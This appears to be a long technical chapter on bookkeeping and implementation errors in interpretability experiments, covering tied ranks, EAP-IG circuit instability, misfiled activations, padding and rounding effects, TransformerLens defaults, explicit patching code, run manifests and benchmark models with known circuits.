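About 26% of the comparisons must have been ties, because correcting the error removes half a win per tie and the AUC fell by 0.130. Testing the code on a classifier that gives every example the same score would have exposed the error, since the AUC should be 0.5 but the faulty code would return 1.0.

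Ties also affect correlations between ranks. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) measured how often 60 language models give in when a user pushes, and the rates took only six distinct values. When the program gave tied models the average of their ranks, one correlation was −0.64. Ranking them by their position in the sorted list instead gave values from −0.55 to −0.63, depending on the models' input order. Shuffling the rows and recalculating is an easy check, because row order should never affect the result.

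These are implementation errors because the code doesn't follow the standard definitions of AUC and rank correlation. A misleading mean of ratios is a method error if the paper defines and calculates it correctly.

### How much do EAP-IG circuits change with the data?

Aggregation can also affect which parts enter a circuit. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is a popular method for finding circuits. It estimates the effect of each edge from gradients at several points between a corrupted input and a clean one, averages the estimates over prompts, and keeps the edges with the largest scores.

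Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the resulting circuits are. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement, and a task that requires the model to give a year later than the one in the prompt. They repeated the analysis on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, on new datasets from the same source, and on paraphrased prompts. They also added random noise of varying strength to the token embeddings and varied the method's settings.

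They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means about 11% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other, and 0.43 means about 40%. They measure faithfulness with circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Jaccard, as reported | Jaccard, five shared combinations | Circuit error, as reported | Circuit error, five shared combinations |
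| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The reported averages cover different numbers of model and task combinations. The detailed results include eight for the bootstrap and the new datasets but only five for paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. On those five, circuit error is nearly the same for new datasets and paraphrases, not half as large for paraphrases as the reported averages suggest. The main finding gets stronger, because the bootstrap circuits overlap even less than the reported average suggests.

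Méloux and colleagues also conclude that resampling makes circuits less faithful, because circuit error was highest under the bootstrap. But their results for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama suggest that the circuits were already poor before resampling. The average error was 0.69 under the bootstrap, and it was also 0.69 on the original dataset in every setting that took replacement values from corrupted prompts.

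EAP-IG's IOI circuits for this model were also tiny, with between 6 and 12 edges on the original dataset. Replacing one edge out of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8, or 0.75. GPT-2 small had an index of 1.00 on the agreement task, probably because its circuit usually consisted of a single edge. The study gives good evidence that very small EAP-IG circuits are unstable, but it can't show that larger and more faithful ones would be unstable too.

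Part of the instability arises because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. With the gradient estimates, the variation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is enough to reorder edges near the cut-off, but not to confuse a strong edge with a negligible one.

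In some cases, the settings made an even bigger difference. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one choice of aggregation rule and replacement value gave a circuit with 28 edges, and another gave one with 10. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges, yet their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20. In GPT-2 small, 330 circuits found under many different settings together used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the edge from head 9.9 to the logits appeared in 84% of them. So there may be a stable core of edges, with others that vary with the settings, a possibility Méloux and colleagues also raise.

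They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8. Only one circuit reached that threshold, a circuit in GPT-2 small that probably has only one edge. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the type and strength of the intervention.

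A better estimator can reduce some of this instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, which is more accurate when the activation changes unevenly. They ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset. The circuits from their method overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, but circuits still differed between templates.

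### Recomputing the reported number

Most of the faults in this section are easy to find if the researchers save a record for every example. Each record needs the prompt's identifier, its template, the training seed, the condition, the raw measurements and a status such as "scored" or "unreadable". The raw logit differences are more useful than a saved ratio, because a reader can't recover 0.3 and 0.1 from "300%".

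Someone can then write a short program that calculates the headline number from these rows without calling the original aggregation code. The three prompts at the start of this section are a good test case, because the program should return 79%, 150% or 75%, depending on the rule the paper names. If its result for the real data differs from the published one, the cause is usually a different rule, a missing group of rows or a different weight per batch.

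The paper should also state how many examples remain after each step and why the others dropped out. İşcan's main experiment started with 46 eligible combinations of task and model and used 40. A stricter recount gave 28, which İşcan also reports. His protocol also blocks the analysis when the number of stored rows differs from the number expected, so a crashed batch can't shrink the sample unnoticed.

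The confidence interval should come from resampling the unit that the claim is about and repeating the whole calculation each time. For the IOI circuit's faithfulness, that means resampling templates, then prompts within each template, and recalculating the ratio of means. If the claim is about which heads belong to the circuit, each repetition has to include the search for the circuit. With only three or four templates, reporting the result for each one is more informative than an interval.

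## Do the stored activations belong to the right examples?

Recomputing a result from saved activations works only if each row is labeled with the prompt that produced it. Only the program's bookkeeping links a row to its prompt, because nothing in the activation shows where it came from. In GPT-2 small, for example, the residual stream at one token is a list of 768 numbers, and the list for one prompt looks much like the list for any other.

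Matching saved values to the wrong examples can leave the main reported number unchanged. Suppose two prompts have clean logit differences of 4 and 2, and patching a head lowers them to 3 and 1, a drop of 1 each. If the program loads the saved clean values in reverse order, the computed drops become −1 and 3, which still average 1. Reordering the saved baseline never changes the average drop, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. But it makes the ratio for each prompt unreliable, along with any claim about which prompts depend on the head. Shuffling the donor activations is worse, because then the patched runs themselves are wrong.

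| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| An identifier for each example | Nobody can match two files that list the examples in different orders |
| The order of processing and the chunk | Nobody can reconstruct how the program filled the file |
| The corrupted partner of each clean prompt | The donor activation comes from a different sentence |
| The number of real tokens, the padded length and the padding side | An index such as −1 or 5 picks out a filler token |
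| The layer and token position of each state | A state from one layer passes for a state from another |
| The batch size, the other examples in the batch and the number format | Two correct runs differ and nobody can tell why |

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, keep a similar list for text classifiers, and theirs also includes the software, the device and the rule for numbering token positions.

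### A reshape that mixed up layers and examples

Zhang and colleagues used image fingerprints to verify their prompt pairs but still stored most of their activations under the wrong examples. They studied whether a model's internal states show that a request is unsafe given a particular photograph, such as a request for how to serve a dish when the photograph shows it has spoiled. Their two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, read the image before the request. Each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the states at the image tokens can't depend on the request. The team could therefore check their code by replacing the request with a placeholder or another example's request, which should leave the image states unchanged.

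The check failed. For the same examples, two pipelines produced image states that differed by up to 370. Yet the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, stayed above 0.99.

The faulty extractor processed the examples in chunks. For each chunk, it added the states from every layer to one long list. At the end, it cut the list into layers as if all the examples for the first layer came first. Take two layers and two chunks, the first with examples A and B and the second with C and D. If A0 is A's state at layer 0, the list is:

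```
A0  B0  A1  B1  C0  D0  C1  D1
```

Cutting it into two layers of four examples gives this:

| | Example A | Example B | Example C | Example D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed as layer 0 | A0 | B0 | A1 | B1 |
| Filed as layer 1 | C0 | D0 | C1 | D1 |

Half of "layer 0" is now layer-1 states from the wrong examples. The result has the expected shape, so the program raises no error. A probe trained on this file would probably find little information about safety, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent safety.

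The first chunk of the first layer and the last chunk of the last layer (C1 and D1 here) both end up in the right place, although Zhang and colleagues write that only the first does. Someone who spot-checked the first and last entries in the file would therefore find both correct. The problem gets worse with more data, because with 100 equal chunks only 1% of the first layer is right.

The repair is to cut each chunk into layers before joining the chunks. In simplified form, where `d` is the length of one state:

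```python
# wrong: one reshape over the whole run
states = np.array(flat_list).reshape(n_layers, n_examples, d)

# right: reshape each chunk, then join along the example axis
states = np.concatenate(
    [np.array(c).reshape(n_layers, -1, d) for c in chunks], axis=1)
```

### Three wrong explanations and the right one

The team published its failed explanations along with the correct one. It first considered whether the text of the request was affecting the image states. The states with a placeholder matched those with a swapped request, exactly in SmolVLM2 and to within 0.0038 in Qwen3-VL, while both differed from the states with the real request. If the request's words had been affecting the image states, the placeholder and swapped versions should have differed too. They matched because both came from a single pass through the extractor, which apparently assigned them to the wrong examples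 in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues next checked for an indexing error by finding, for each example, the most similar state in the other pipeline's file. That state had the matching label for at most 1% of examples. I think this is what we should expect if rows had changed places, because each example's closest match would then sit under a different label. Zhang and colleagues argued the reverse, that the row with the matching label would still be the closest, and so took the result as evidence against an indexing error.

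The cause turned out to be a kind of indexing error, so at this step they dismissed the correct type of explanation. It is more useful to check whether any row in the file, at any layer, contains a near-exact copy of the state.

They then tested whether an example's state depended on the other examples in its batch. They extracted states for the same 64 examples alone, with their neighbours in the file, with the neighbours the earlier pipeline had used, and with a shuffled partner. The states were bit-for-bit identical in all four cases.

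The two pipelines gave the model identical inputs and, when they ran in the same process, got identical states back, so the difference had to arise after the model had finished, when the states were saved. The team searched the saved file for a known state and found it under the wrong example and the wrong layer. After the team fixed this, the two pipelines agreed exactly for SmolVLM2. For Qwen3-VL, the typical difference at the deepest layer fell from about 300 to 0.83, and the team attributes the remaining difference to rounding.

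The high cosine similarity was misleading because it mostly reflects what all the states have in common. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second numbers have opposite signs. Internal states often share a large common part, which probably explains the 0.99 here. When Zhang and colleagues made a harmless change, spreading a model over several devices, the average similarity was 0.99998 and the lowest was 0.9997. A check should therefore compare the similarity of matching rows with that of deliberately mismatched rows, since any two examples may score 0.99.

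### Padding and token positions

Prompts in a batch must have the same length, so the program adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. An attention mask stops the model from using the filler, but the analysis code has to avoid it as well.

Kasa and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which state to read, using 64 texts and classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2. When they rearranged the other texts in a batch of fixed shape, no labels changed under rules that found the correct token or averaged only the real tokens. Always reading the last column changed 3 of the 64 labels in BERT. In GPT-2, including the padding in an average or a sum changed 28. Always reading the first column changed all 64, but in a harsher test that moved the padding from one side of the text to the other.

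Padding on the left makes the index −1 safe, because the last column then always holds a real token, but it can shift the position numbers. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position. If the code numbers positions by column, a 10-token prompt has positions 0 to 9 on its own and 6 to 15 in a batch padded to 16. Each token then gets a different position vector in the batch than it does alone, so the model receives a different input for the same text.

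Changing the padded length changed 20.1% of labels in the left-padded GPT-2 classifiers. It changed none in BERT, which was padded on the right, and none in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which uses the distances between tokens instead of absolute positions. Kasa and colleagues then trained GPT-2 classifiers with positions counted from the first real token, and none of 25,986 labels changed. When they switched the same models to column numbering, which counts the padding, 5,769 labels (22%) changed, so the test could detect the fault.

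An IOI prompt in GPT-2 small can have different activations depending on the longest prompt in its batch. Patching donor activations from one batch into another with a different padded length may therefore change the positions as well as the names.

Stability alone doesn't prove that a repair worked. In 15 fine-tuned GPT-2 models, correcting the positions only after training left one changed label in 29,463, but five of the models now gave the same answer to every input. Kasa and colleagues therefore also require that the predictions be accurate and varied, and that a deliberately faulty version still fail.

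### Rounding that depends on the batch

Some differences between batches come from the arithmetic itself. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that such differences in language models come mainly from changes in batch size, because the software divides long sums differently for small and large batches. Multiplying one row alone gave a different answer from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows, but each answer was repeatable. It argues that a common explanation, processors finishing in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a graphics processor (GPU).

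On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate text in a separate speed test.

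The length of the padding can have the same effect as the number of examples. After Zhang and colleagues repaired the reshape, removing the request changed the image states by exactly zero in SmolVLM2 but by up to 4.98 in Qwen3-VL. The change in Qwen3-VL came from the difference in length, although it looked as if the request influenced the image. Lengthening the placeholder with meaningless filler moved the image states at the deepest layer by 2.60, more than the 2.06 from removing the request. Once every version had the same length, the difference was exactly zero in both models. The check could still detect a real influence, because putting the request before the image changed the image states by up to 155.7.

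This also limits what the 64-example test can establish. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that a state doesn't depend on its batch, but another example in the batch with a longer prompt can increase the padded length, and in Qwen3-VL that was enough to change the state.

Kasa and colleagues measured how much a classifier's output for the same text changes when one part of the batch changes. They compared fp32, a 32-bit number format with about seven significant digits, and bf16, a 16-bit format with two or three.

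| What changes | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | None, to the last bit |
| The order of the other examples | None, to the last bit |
| The content of the other examples, at the same padded length | None, to the last bit |
| The text's own row in the batch, on a GPU | Logits move by about 0.00001 |
| Batch size, in fp32 | Probabilities move by less than 0.00001 |
| Batch size, in bf16 | One probability moved by 56.7 percentage points |

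Changing only the words in the neighbouring examples can help separate rounding from a bug. Rounding depends on the size and layout of the batch, so this change should have no effect. If it does, the code may be averaging over padding or reading another example's row. Repeating the experiment in fp32 also helps, because a difference caused by rounding should become much smaller, while one caused by storing activations under the wrong example won't.

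Models that convert activations to 8-bit integers while running can be an exception. Some set the rounding scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so the other examples in the batch can affect an example's result. In batches of 256, changing the other examples altered 14 of 384 labels in GPT-2. Fixing the scale beforehand removed the effect.

### When a tiny difference matters

A small change in the scores can alter a yes-or-no result only near a boundary. Let m be the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes, and let TV be half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. Kasa and colleagues prove that the predicted class can change only if

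```
m ≤ 2 × TV
```

If the leading classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the gap between them, m, is 0.10, so the label can't change if TV is below 0.05. The results fit this rule. When the batch size changed in bf16, 30.6% of labels changed where the gap was below 0.01, but only 0.18% changed where it was at least 0.25.

Rounding can move values across a threshold or a ranking cut-off. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed 3.1% of decisions based on a fitted threshold and 12.7% of the membership of the top 1%, and labels changed less often than either. Circuit discovery also selects edges by threshold or rank, so rounding, like variation between prompts, can reorder edges near the cut-off and lead two correct runs to report different circuits.

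When a model generates text, a small numerical difference can change which token it picks at any step. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses. The effect is worse in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought and affect accuracy.

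For patching, the simplest precaution is to run the baseline and the intervention with the same batch size, padded length and number format. Otherwise, a reported effect of 0.01 logits could be smaller than the change caused by rebatching. The experimenter can measure that change by running the unpatched model with both batching setups.

### A model that reads the batch as one input

Some models take in many examples as a single input, so the number of examples changes what an intervention means. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, which predicts values in tables. It reads labelled rows and the rows to be predicted in the same pass.

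The researchers corrupted the input and then restored the activation at one position at a time. With one row to predict, the sequence had 265 positions, and restoring the last one recovered 100% of the original prediction. No other position had much effect. With 64 rows to predict, the sequence had 328 positions, and restoring any one of them recovered little. The paper concludes that the computation can't be traced to a single position when the results are averaged over 64 rows.

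The averaging may explain the whole result. Each additional row adds one position, which suggests that each predicted row has its own position. Restoring one position would then repair one prediction and leave the other 63 corrupted, so the average recovery would be about 1/64, or 1.6%, even if the computation for each row were as concentrated as before. Scoring only the row whose position was restored would test this, as would restoring all 64 positions together.

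Experiments that apply the same intervention to every row don't have this problem. Removing one attention head in the first layer had an effect of 0.078 standard deviations with 64 rows and 0.076 with 512.

The study also measures how widely a head spreads its attention in each example, then averages those measurements. Averaging the attention patterns first would be a related mistake. If a head attends only to column 1 in one example and only to column 2 in another, its attention is fully concentrated both times, but the averaged pattern would make it look evenly split.

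### Testing the alignment

A test with fake data would have revealed the reshape error in seconds. Before running the model, an experimenter can pass the storage code numbers that identify their layer and example, such as 1,000 × layer + example number. If examples A to D are numbered 0 to 3, the entry for example C at layer 0 should be 2. The faulty extractor would return 1,000, which belongs to example A at layer 1.

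Real data needs a second test, because the fault may lie in how the program builds its batches. The experimenter picks examples from the middle of the file as well as the ends. She extracts the activations for each example alone, in its usual batch and in a shuffled batch, then compares them by identifier. If any don't match, she searches every row and layer for a close copy. If she finds one, the program stored the activations in the wrong place. Otherwise, the fault probably lies in the input, the padding or the arithmetic.

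When code combines two files, it should join the records by identifier, never by position. Zhang and colleagues found this out through another bug. Each comparison in their data consisted of two samples, and one list assigned every sample to training, calibration or testing. Several scripts paired that list with a list of comparisons, which was half as long:

| Comparison | Correct assignment | Entry the script used | Assignment it received |
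| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Training | Comparison 0, first sample | Training |
| 1 | Testing | Comparison 0, second sample | Training |
| 2 | Training | Comparison 1, first sample | Testing |
| 3 | Calibration | Comparison 1, second sample | Testing |

(The assignments are invented.) Python's `zip` function, which pairs two lists item by item, stopped at the end of the shorter list without raising an error. Correcting the tables changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the conclusion about which of two kinds of safety probe worked better. Newer versions of Python can reject lists of unequal length with `zip(a, b, strict=True)`, but that wouldn't catch two lists of equal length in different orders.

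Each record should include a hash of the input the model received, including the token IDs, attention mask, position IDs and any image. A hash of the text alone isn't enough, because it stays the same when padding shifts every position. If the hash of a text or file is also its identifier, duplicates in the dataset need a counter to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues now extract the real, placeholder and swapped versions in one process, and their program stops if the three lengths differ. This prevents differences between two pipelines from looking like differences in the model. This setup can't detect an error that misfiles all three versions in the same way, so the test with fake data is still necessary.

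## How can experiment code say exactly what it computes?

"Layer 0" could mean the token embeddings or the output of the first layer. A test with fake data can confirm that a program stores a state under that name, but not that the programmer and the reader mean the same thing by it. Debugging doesn't help with this kind of ambiguity, because the code does what its author intended even though the reader misunderstands it.

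### Five ambiguous terms

| Term | One reading | Another reading | How the two differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Layer 5" | The fifth layer | The sixth layer, counting from zero | Entry 5 or entry 6 in a list of hidden states |
| "Clean" | The run that supplies the activation | The run that receives it | A test of whether the activation is sufficient or necessary |
| "Ablate" | Replace with zero | Replace with the mean | An effect of 2 or 0 for the constant head described earlier |
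| "Last token" | The last real token | The last column of a padded batch | The word "to" or a filler token |
| "Accuracy" | Share of correct tokens | Share of correct answers | 83% or 50% |

The accuracy figures come from an invented model that gives four answers of three tokens each and gets one token wrong in each of two answers. Ten of the 12 tokens are right, but only two of the four answers are entirely right.

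GPT-2 small has 12 layers but 13 entries in its list of hidden states, because the list starts with the embeddings. "The last layer" can also be ambiguous, because the last entry in the list can differ from the output called `last_hidden_state`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, this happens because some models normalise the final hidden state before returning it.

"Ablate" is ambiguous even in careful writing. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses "ablated" for replacement with zero, mean or resampled values. If a methods section uses only that word, readers can't tell which kind of value was used.

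### Choices hidden in library defaults

If the experimenter doesn't choose a setting, the library uses its default. TransformerLens is an open-source library that gives the main activations in a model a name and a hook. By default, it puts a start-of-sequence token in front of every text, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a copy of the source code that marks which lines the tests run.

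GPT-2's own tokenizer doesn't add this token. In "When Mary and John went to the store", it puts "Mary" at position 1, while TransformerLens puts it at position 2. Someone who looks up the position with the tokenizer and then patches position 1 in TransformerLens will patch "When" instead. According to notes in the source code, this setting causes most off-by-one position errors.

TransformerLens's original loader also changes the model's weights, in ways that simplify analysis without changing which token the model predicts. It merges the learned part of each normalisation step into the weights that follow. It also subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, and from the matrix that converts the stream into logits. The last change shifts all the logits at a given token position by the same amount. If Mary's logit is 15.0, John's is 11.5 and the average over the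 vocabulary is 5.0, the new values are 10.0 and 6.5. The difference between them is still 3.5, but a reported value for Mary's logit alone depends on whether the loader made this change.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, April 2026) announced a new loader that leaves the weights as they are. To get the old behaviour, users must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, raw weights give wrong results for direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds to a logit. A researcher who moves an old notebook to the new loader and forgets the extra call could therefore publish wrong attributions.

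The documentation is unclear about whether such a notebook would crash. The migration guide presents the old hook names as working on the new loader, but the page on compatibility mode says they exist only after someone turns the mode on. A crash would be better because it would alert the researcher to the change. Turning the mode on also alters the weights in place, and the only way to undo this is to reload the model. The same line in a notebook can therefore return different numbers before and after someone runs the cell that turns the mode on.

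No single setting suits every analysis. Example code from Tuned Lens, a tool that reads predictions from a model's intermediate states, turns off merging of the normalisation step because the tool applies the final normalisation itself. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they use. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors of around 0.002 in the logits of one such model, Mixtral, at half precision, and recommends skipping the preprocessing.

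### Rewriting one function call

The experiment on head 9.9 might appear in code as:

```python
effect = patch(model, clean, corrupted, layer=9, head=9, pos=-1)
```

This line doesn't show which run receives the activation, whether counting starts at zero or one, or whether −1 can pick out a filler token. Two readings of each already give eight possible experiments, and the line leaves out the metric altogether. An explicit version could look like this:

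```python
effect = patch_effect(
    model=gpt2_small_raw_weights,
    source_run=three_name_prompts,       # supplies the activations
    destination_run=ioi_prompts,         # receives them
    pair_by="prompt_id",
    site=HeadOutput(layer=9, head=9, count_from=0),
    positions="last_real_token",
    replacement="matched_source_prompt",
    metric=LogitDifference(correct="indirect_object", wrong="subject"),
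    effect="unpatched_minus_patched",
    aggregation="mean_over_prompts",
)
```

| Argument | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| `model` | Weights that the loader has changed |
| `source_run`, `destination_run` | Patching in the opposite direction |
| `pair_by` | Matching prompts by their order in two lists |
| `site` | Head 8.8 (the result of counting from one), or the whole attention block |
| `positions` | A filler token, or every token |
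| `replacement` | Zero, a mean, or a value from an unrelated prompt |
| `metric` | A probability, or Mary's logit alone |
| `effect` | A flipped sign, or a comparison with the corrupted run |
| `aggregation` | An average of ratios |

None of these arguments should have a default value. In Python, a function defined as `def patch_effect(*, model, source_run, ...)` requires the caller to name each argument and raises an error if one is missing. A library update then can't change the experiment by changing this function's defaults.

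`last_real_token` could still have a bug, such as picking the last column. But a test can now catch the error, because the name states what the code should do. With `pos=-1`, a reader couldn't tell whether the author meant to pick the last column.

### Labels that the program can check

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a table of effects for all its heads is square. If the code swaps the rows and columns, the table keeps its shape, but heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 appear as 6.9, 9.9 and 0.10. Head 9.9 stays in place, so someone who checks only that head won't notice the swap.

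Named dimensions prevent this mistake. With a labelled array, such as those in the Python library xarray, the programmer writes `effects.sel(layer=9, head=6)` and gets the right head whichever way round the table is. Names can also help with reshaping. The extractor that mixed up layers and examples had to turn one long list into a table. With the library einops, a programmer would write the order of the list into the command:

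```python
states = rearrange(flat_list, "(chunk layer example) d -> layer (chunk example) d",
                   chunk=n_chunks, layer=n_layers)
```

This works when all chunks are the same size. The programmer could still write the wrong order, but a reviewer could compare the stated order with the loop that built the list.

TransformerLens writes dimension names into its type annotations. The residual stream is `"batch pos d_model"`, and the loss per token is `"batch pos-1"`. The loss has one fewer position because the model's final prediction has no next token to be compared with. Entry 5 of the losses is therefore the loss on token 6, which is easy to miss without the annotation.

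Python ignores these annotations unless a separate checker enforces them, and it always ignores comments. The code therefore runs even though one comment in the same file gives the last dimension of the position embeddings as `d__dictmodel`, which looks like a search-and-replace accident.

A typed configuration lists the values each setting may take. TransformerLens allows only "left" or "right" for the padding side, so a type checker can reject a misspelling. A similar list for ablation would make the experimenter choose zero, a mean or a resampled value. Types help less with layer numbers, because 5 is a valid integer whether layers are counted from zero or one. The library's newer hook names make the layer clearer, because `blocks.5.hook_in` and `blocks.5.hook_out` are the input and output of the same layer, counted from zero.

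Even a standard name can refer to different activations in different models. In compatibility mode, the names for the inputs to attention and MLP blocks normally refer to the residual stream before normalisation. In models that normalise at a different point, such as OLMo 2, they refer to the stream after attention. *nnterp* (2025), a library that gives 21 families of models a common set of names, includes tests that users can run on a new model. According to its documentation, the tests catch common problems but may miss a wrongly identified module or a subtle bug in the attention hooks.

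### Manifests and invariants

Explicit code can still run on the wrong version of the prompts or the model. A run manifest is a file that identifies everything an experiment used, including the model file, prompts, library versions, settings and random seeds. In the manifest for an experiment on head 9.9, "GPT-2 small in TransformerLens" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify the loader or show whether the weights were preprocessed.

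İşcan used manifests in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (June 2026), a study of whether feedback helps small models repair failed programs. Before generating anything, he put the task list, fingerprints of the model files and hashes of the first prompts under version control. If someone later changed one of those prompts, its hash would no longer match.

An executable invariant is a condition that must hold if the code is right and that the program checks as it runs. One of İşcan's invariants required a complete set of 7,000 records, one for each of 350 combinations of task and model, five kinds of prompt and four attempts. Another required the overall totals to equal the sum of the totals for each model and benchmark. He added this second invariant after a bug in which the code identified results by task alone. The same task occurred with several models, so 290 results collapsed into 202.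 Each record now has an identifier made from the benchmark, the model and the task.

The hook checks described earlier can also run as invariants, during every experiment instead of once at the start.

An invariant can also be ambiguous. To detect outputs copied from an earlier experiment, İşcan's audit checked for identical text produced by identical prompts. It found 34 matches among the 7,000 records and failed the run. The random seeds were all different, so the models had written the same program twice. İşcan changed the audit so that it only counts identical texts as a diagnostic but still fails if a seed repeats.

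### When a measurement is missing

A follow-up experiment in the same study failed its audit for a different reason. İşcan added a sixth kind of prompt, which told the model that its solution had failed but didn't show the failed code. He used two kinds of prompt from the main run as baselines, one with no feedback and one that included the failed code. The follow-up covered the 290 combinations in the main sample and 60 more.

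The audit reported 120 missing-baseline errors, two for each of the 60 extra combinations. Before changing any code, İşcan checked and found that the records existed. The loader had read only the collection for the main sample.

A more lenient program might have counted each missing baseline as a failed repair. The results would have looked normal, because the baseline prompts, which included the failed code, solved only 8 of the 290 main combinations. On the 60 extra combinations, the new prompt solved six that the baseline missed, and the baseline solved two that the new prompt missed, so the new prompt led by four. Counting every baseline as a failure would have increased that lead to at least six and hidden the two cases where the baseline did better. A program that skipped missing records would have dropped all 60 combinations without a warning.

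İşcan's fix made the loader read both collections. Switching off the check would also have removed the errors, so he required the new code to pass two tests, which he calls executable counterexamples:

1. The program must find the baseline for one of the extra combinations.
2. When someone deliberately deletes a baseline, the program must still fail.

The first test rules out a repair that doesn't work, and the second rules out one that works by ignoring missing records. The fix didn't change any outputs or scores.

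İşcan reports the original status, "AUDIT-FAILURE", next to the amended one and gives the reason for the change. He notes that a dated amendment carries less weight than an unchanged plan. If he had reported only the final pass, readers wouldn't know he had changed the audit after it failed.

The same principle applies to patching. TransformerLens computes each head's output separately only if the experimenter turns on a setting. If she tries to attach a hook to that output while the setting is off, the library raises an error. Without the error, the hook would never run and head 9.9 would appear to have an effect of exactly zero. Other problems produce only a warning, which is easy to overlook in a long log. For example, the library logs a warning when it ignores a requested padding side because the model has no tokenizer.

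### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

TransformerLens's tests cover 66% of the file that defines its original model class. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, but it can't show whether the tests' expected results are correct. A programmer who misunderstands a definition may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests.

In one programmer's account of reproducing a well-known result, the code for scoring induction heads was off by one position. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. In "A B C A B C", an induction head at the second A attends to the first B, because B followed A the first time. The programmer's score measured attention to the first A instead. If each copy has N tokens, the correct target for position q is q − N + 1, but the code used q − N.

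The tests passed because they also expected q − N. The programmer noticed the error only while writing an explanation, when the worked example didn't fit the original paper's definition. The main result didn't reveal the error, because the programmer reported finding all five known induction heads both before and after the correction. The account doesn't explain how the code found them with the wrong formula. The corrected code has a new test that requires a score of zero for a made-up head that attends only to the old target.

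A better test would have been to work through "A B C A B C" by hand from the paper's definition, because the expected answer has to come from something other than the programmer's understanding of the code.

### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can get such answers from models whose mechanism they chose in advance. They can compile a transformer from a known program, but most of its weights and activations are zero, so a method could work on it and fail on an ordinary model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers trained to look more natural while still following a known circuit. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

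The training combines three goals:

1. The model must give the right output when nobody intervenes.
2. Each component in the circuit must match a step of the known program. The researchers replace that step's value with its value from another input, make the corresponding swap in the model, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
3. Components outside the circuit must not matter. The researchers swap their activations in the same way and penalise any change in the output.

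The team added the third goal to an existing method. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the model has one component that computes this and two others that add x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so the model meets the first two goals. But swapping the activation of only one extra component changes the output, which violates the third. The team trained the 16 main models until every output in both kinds of swap test was correct on a separate set of inputs.

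An auditor can use such a model to test an analysis runner. If x is 1 in the destination run and 5 in the source run, patching the circuit component should change the output from 5 to 17. Patching a component outside the circuit should leave it at 5. A hook that does nothing or a runner that patches the wrong component would give 5 both times.

The models can also test methods for finding circuits. Gupta and colleagues used them to compare five such methods. Edge attribution patching did poorly, while the version with integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC, a slower method that removes edges and measures the effect directly.

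*InterpBench* also helps when testing AI agents, which may remember published answers about well-known circuits such as the one for IOI but are less likely to have read about its small circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these circuits to test agents' explanations. The source programs show the true role of each of the 163 labelled components.

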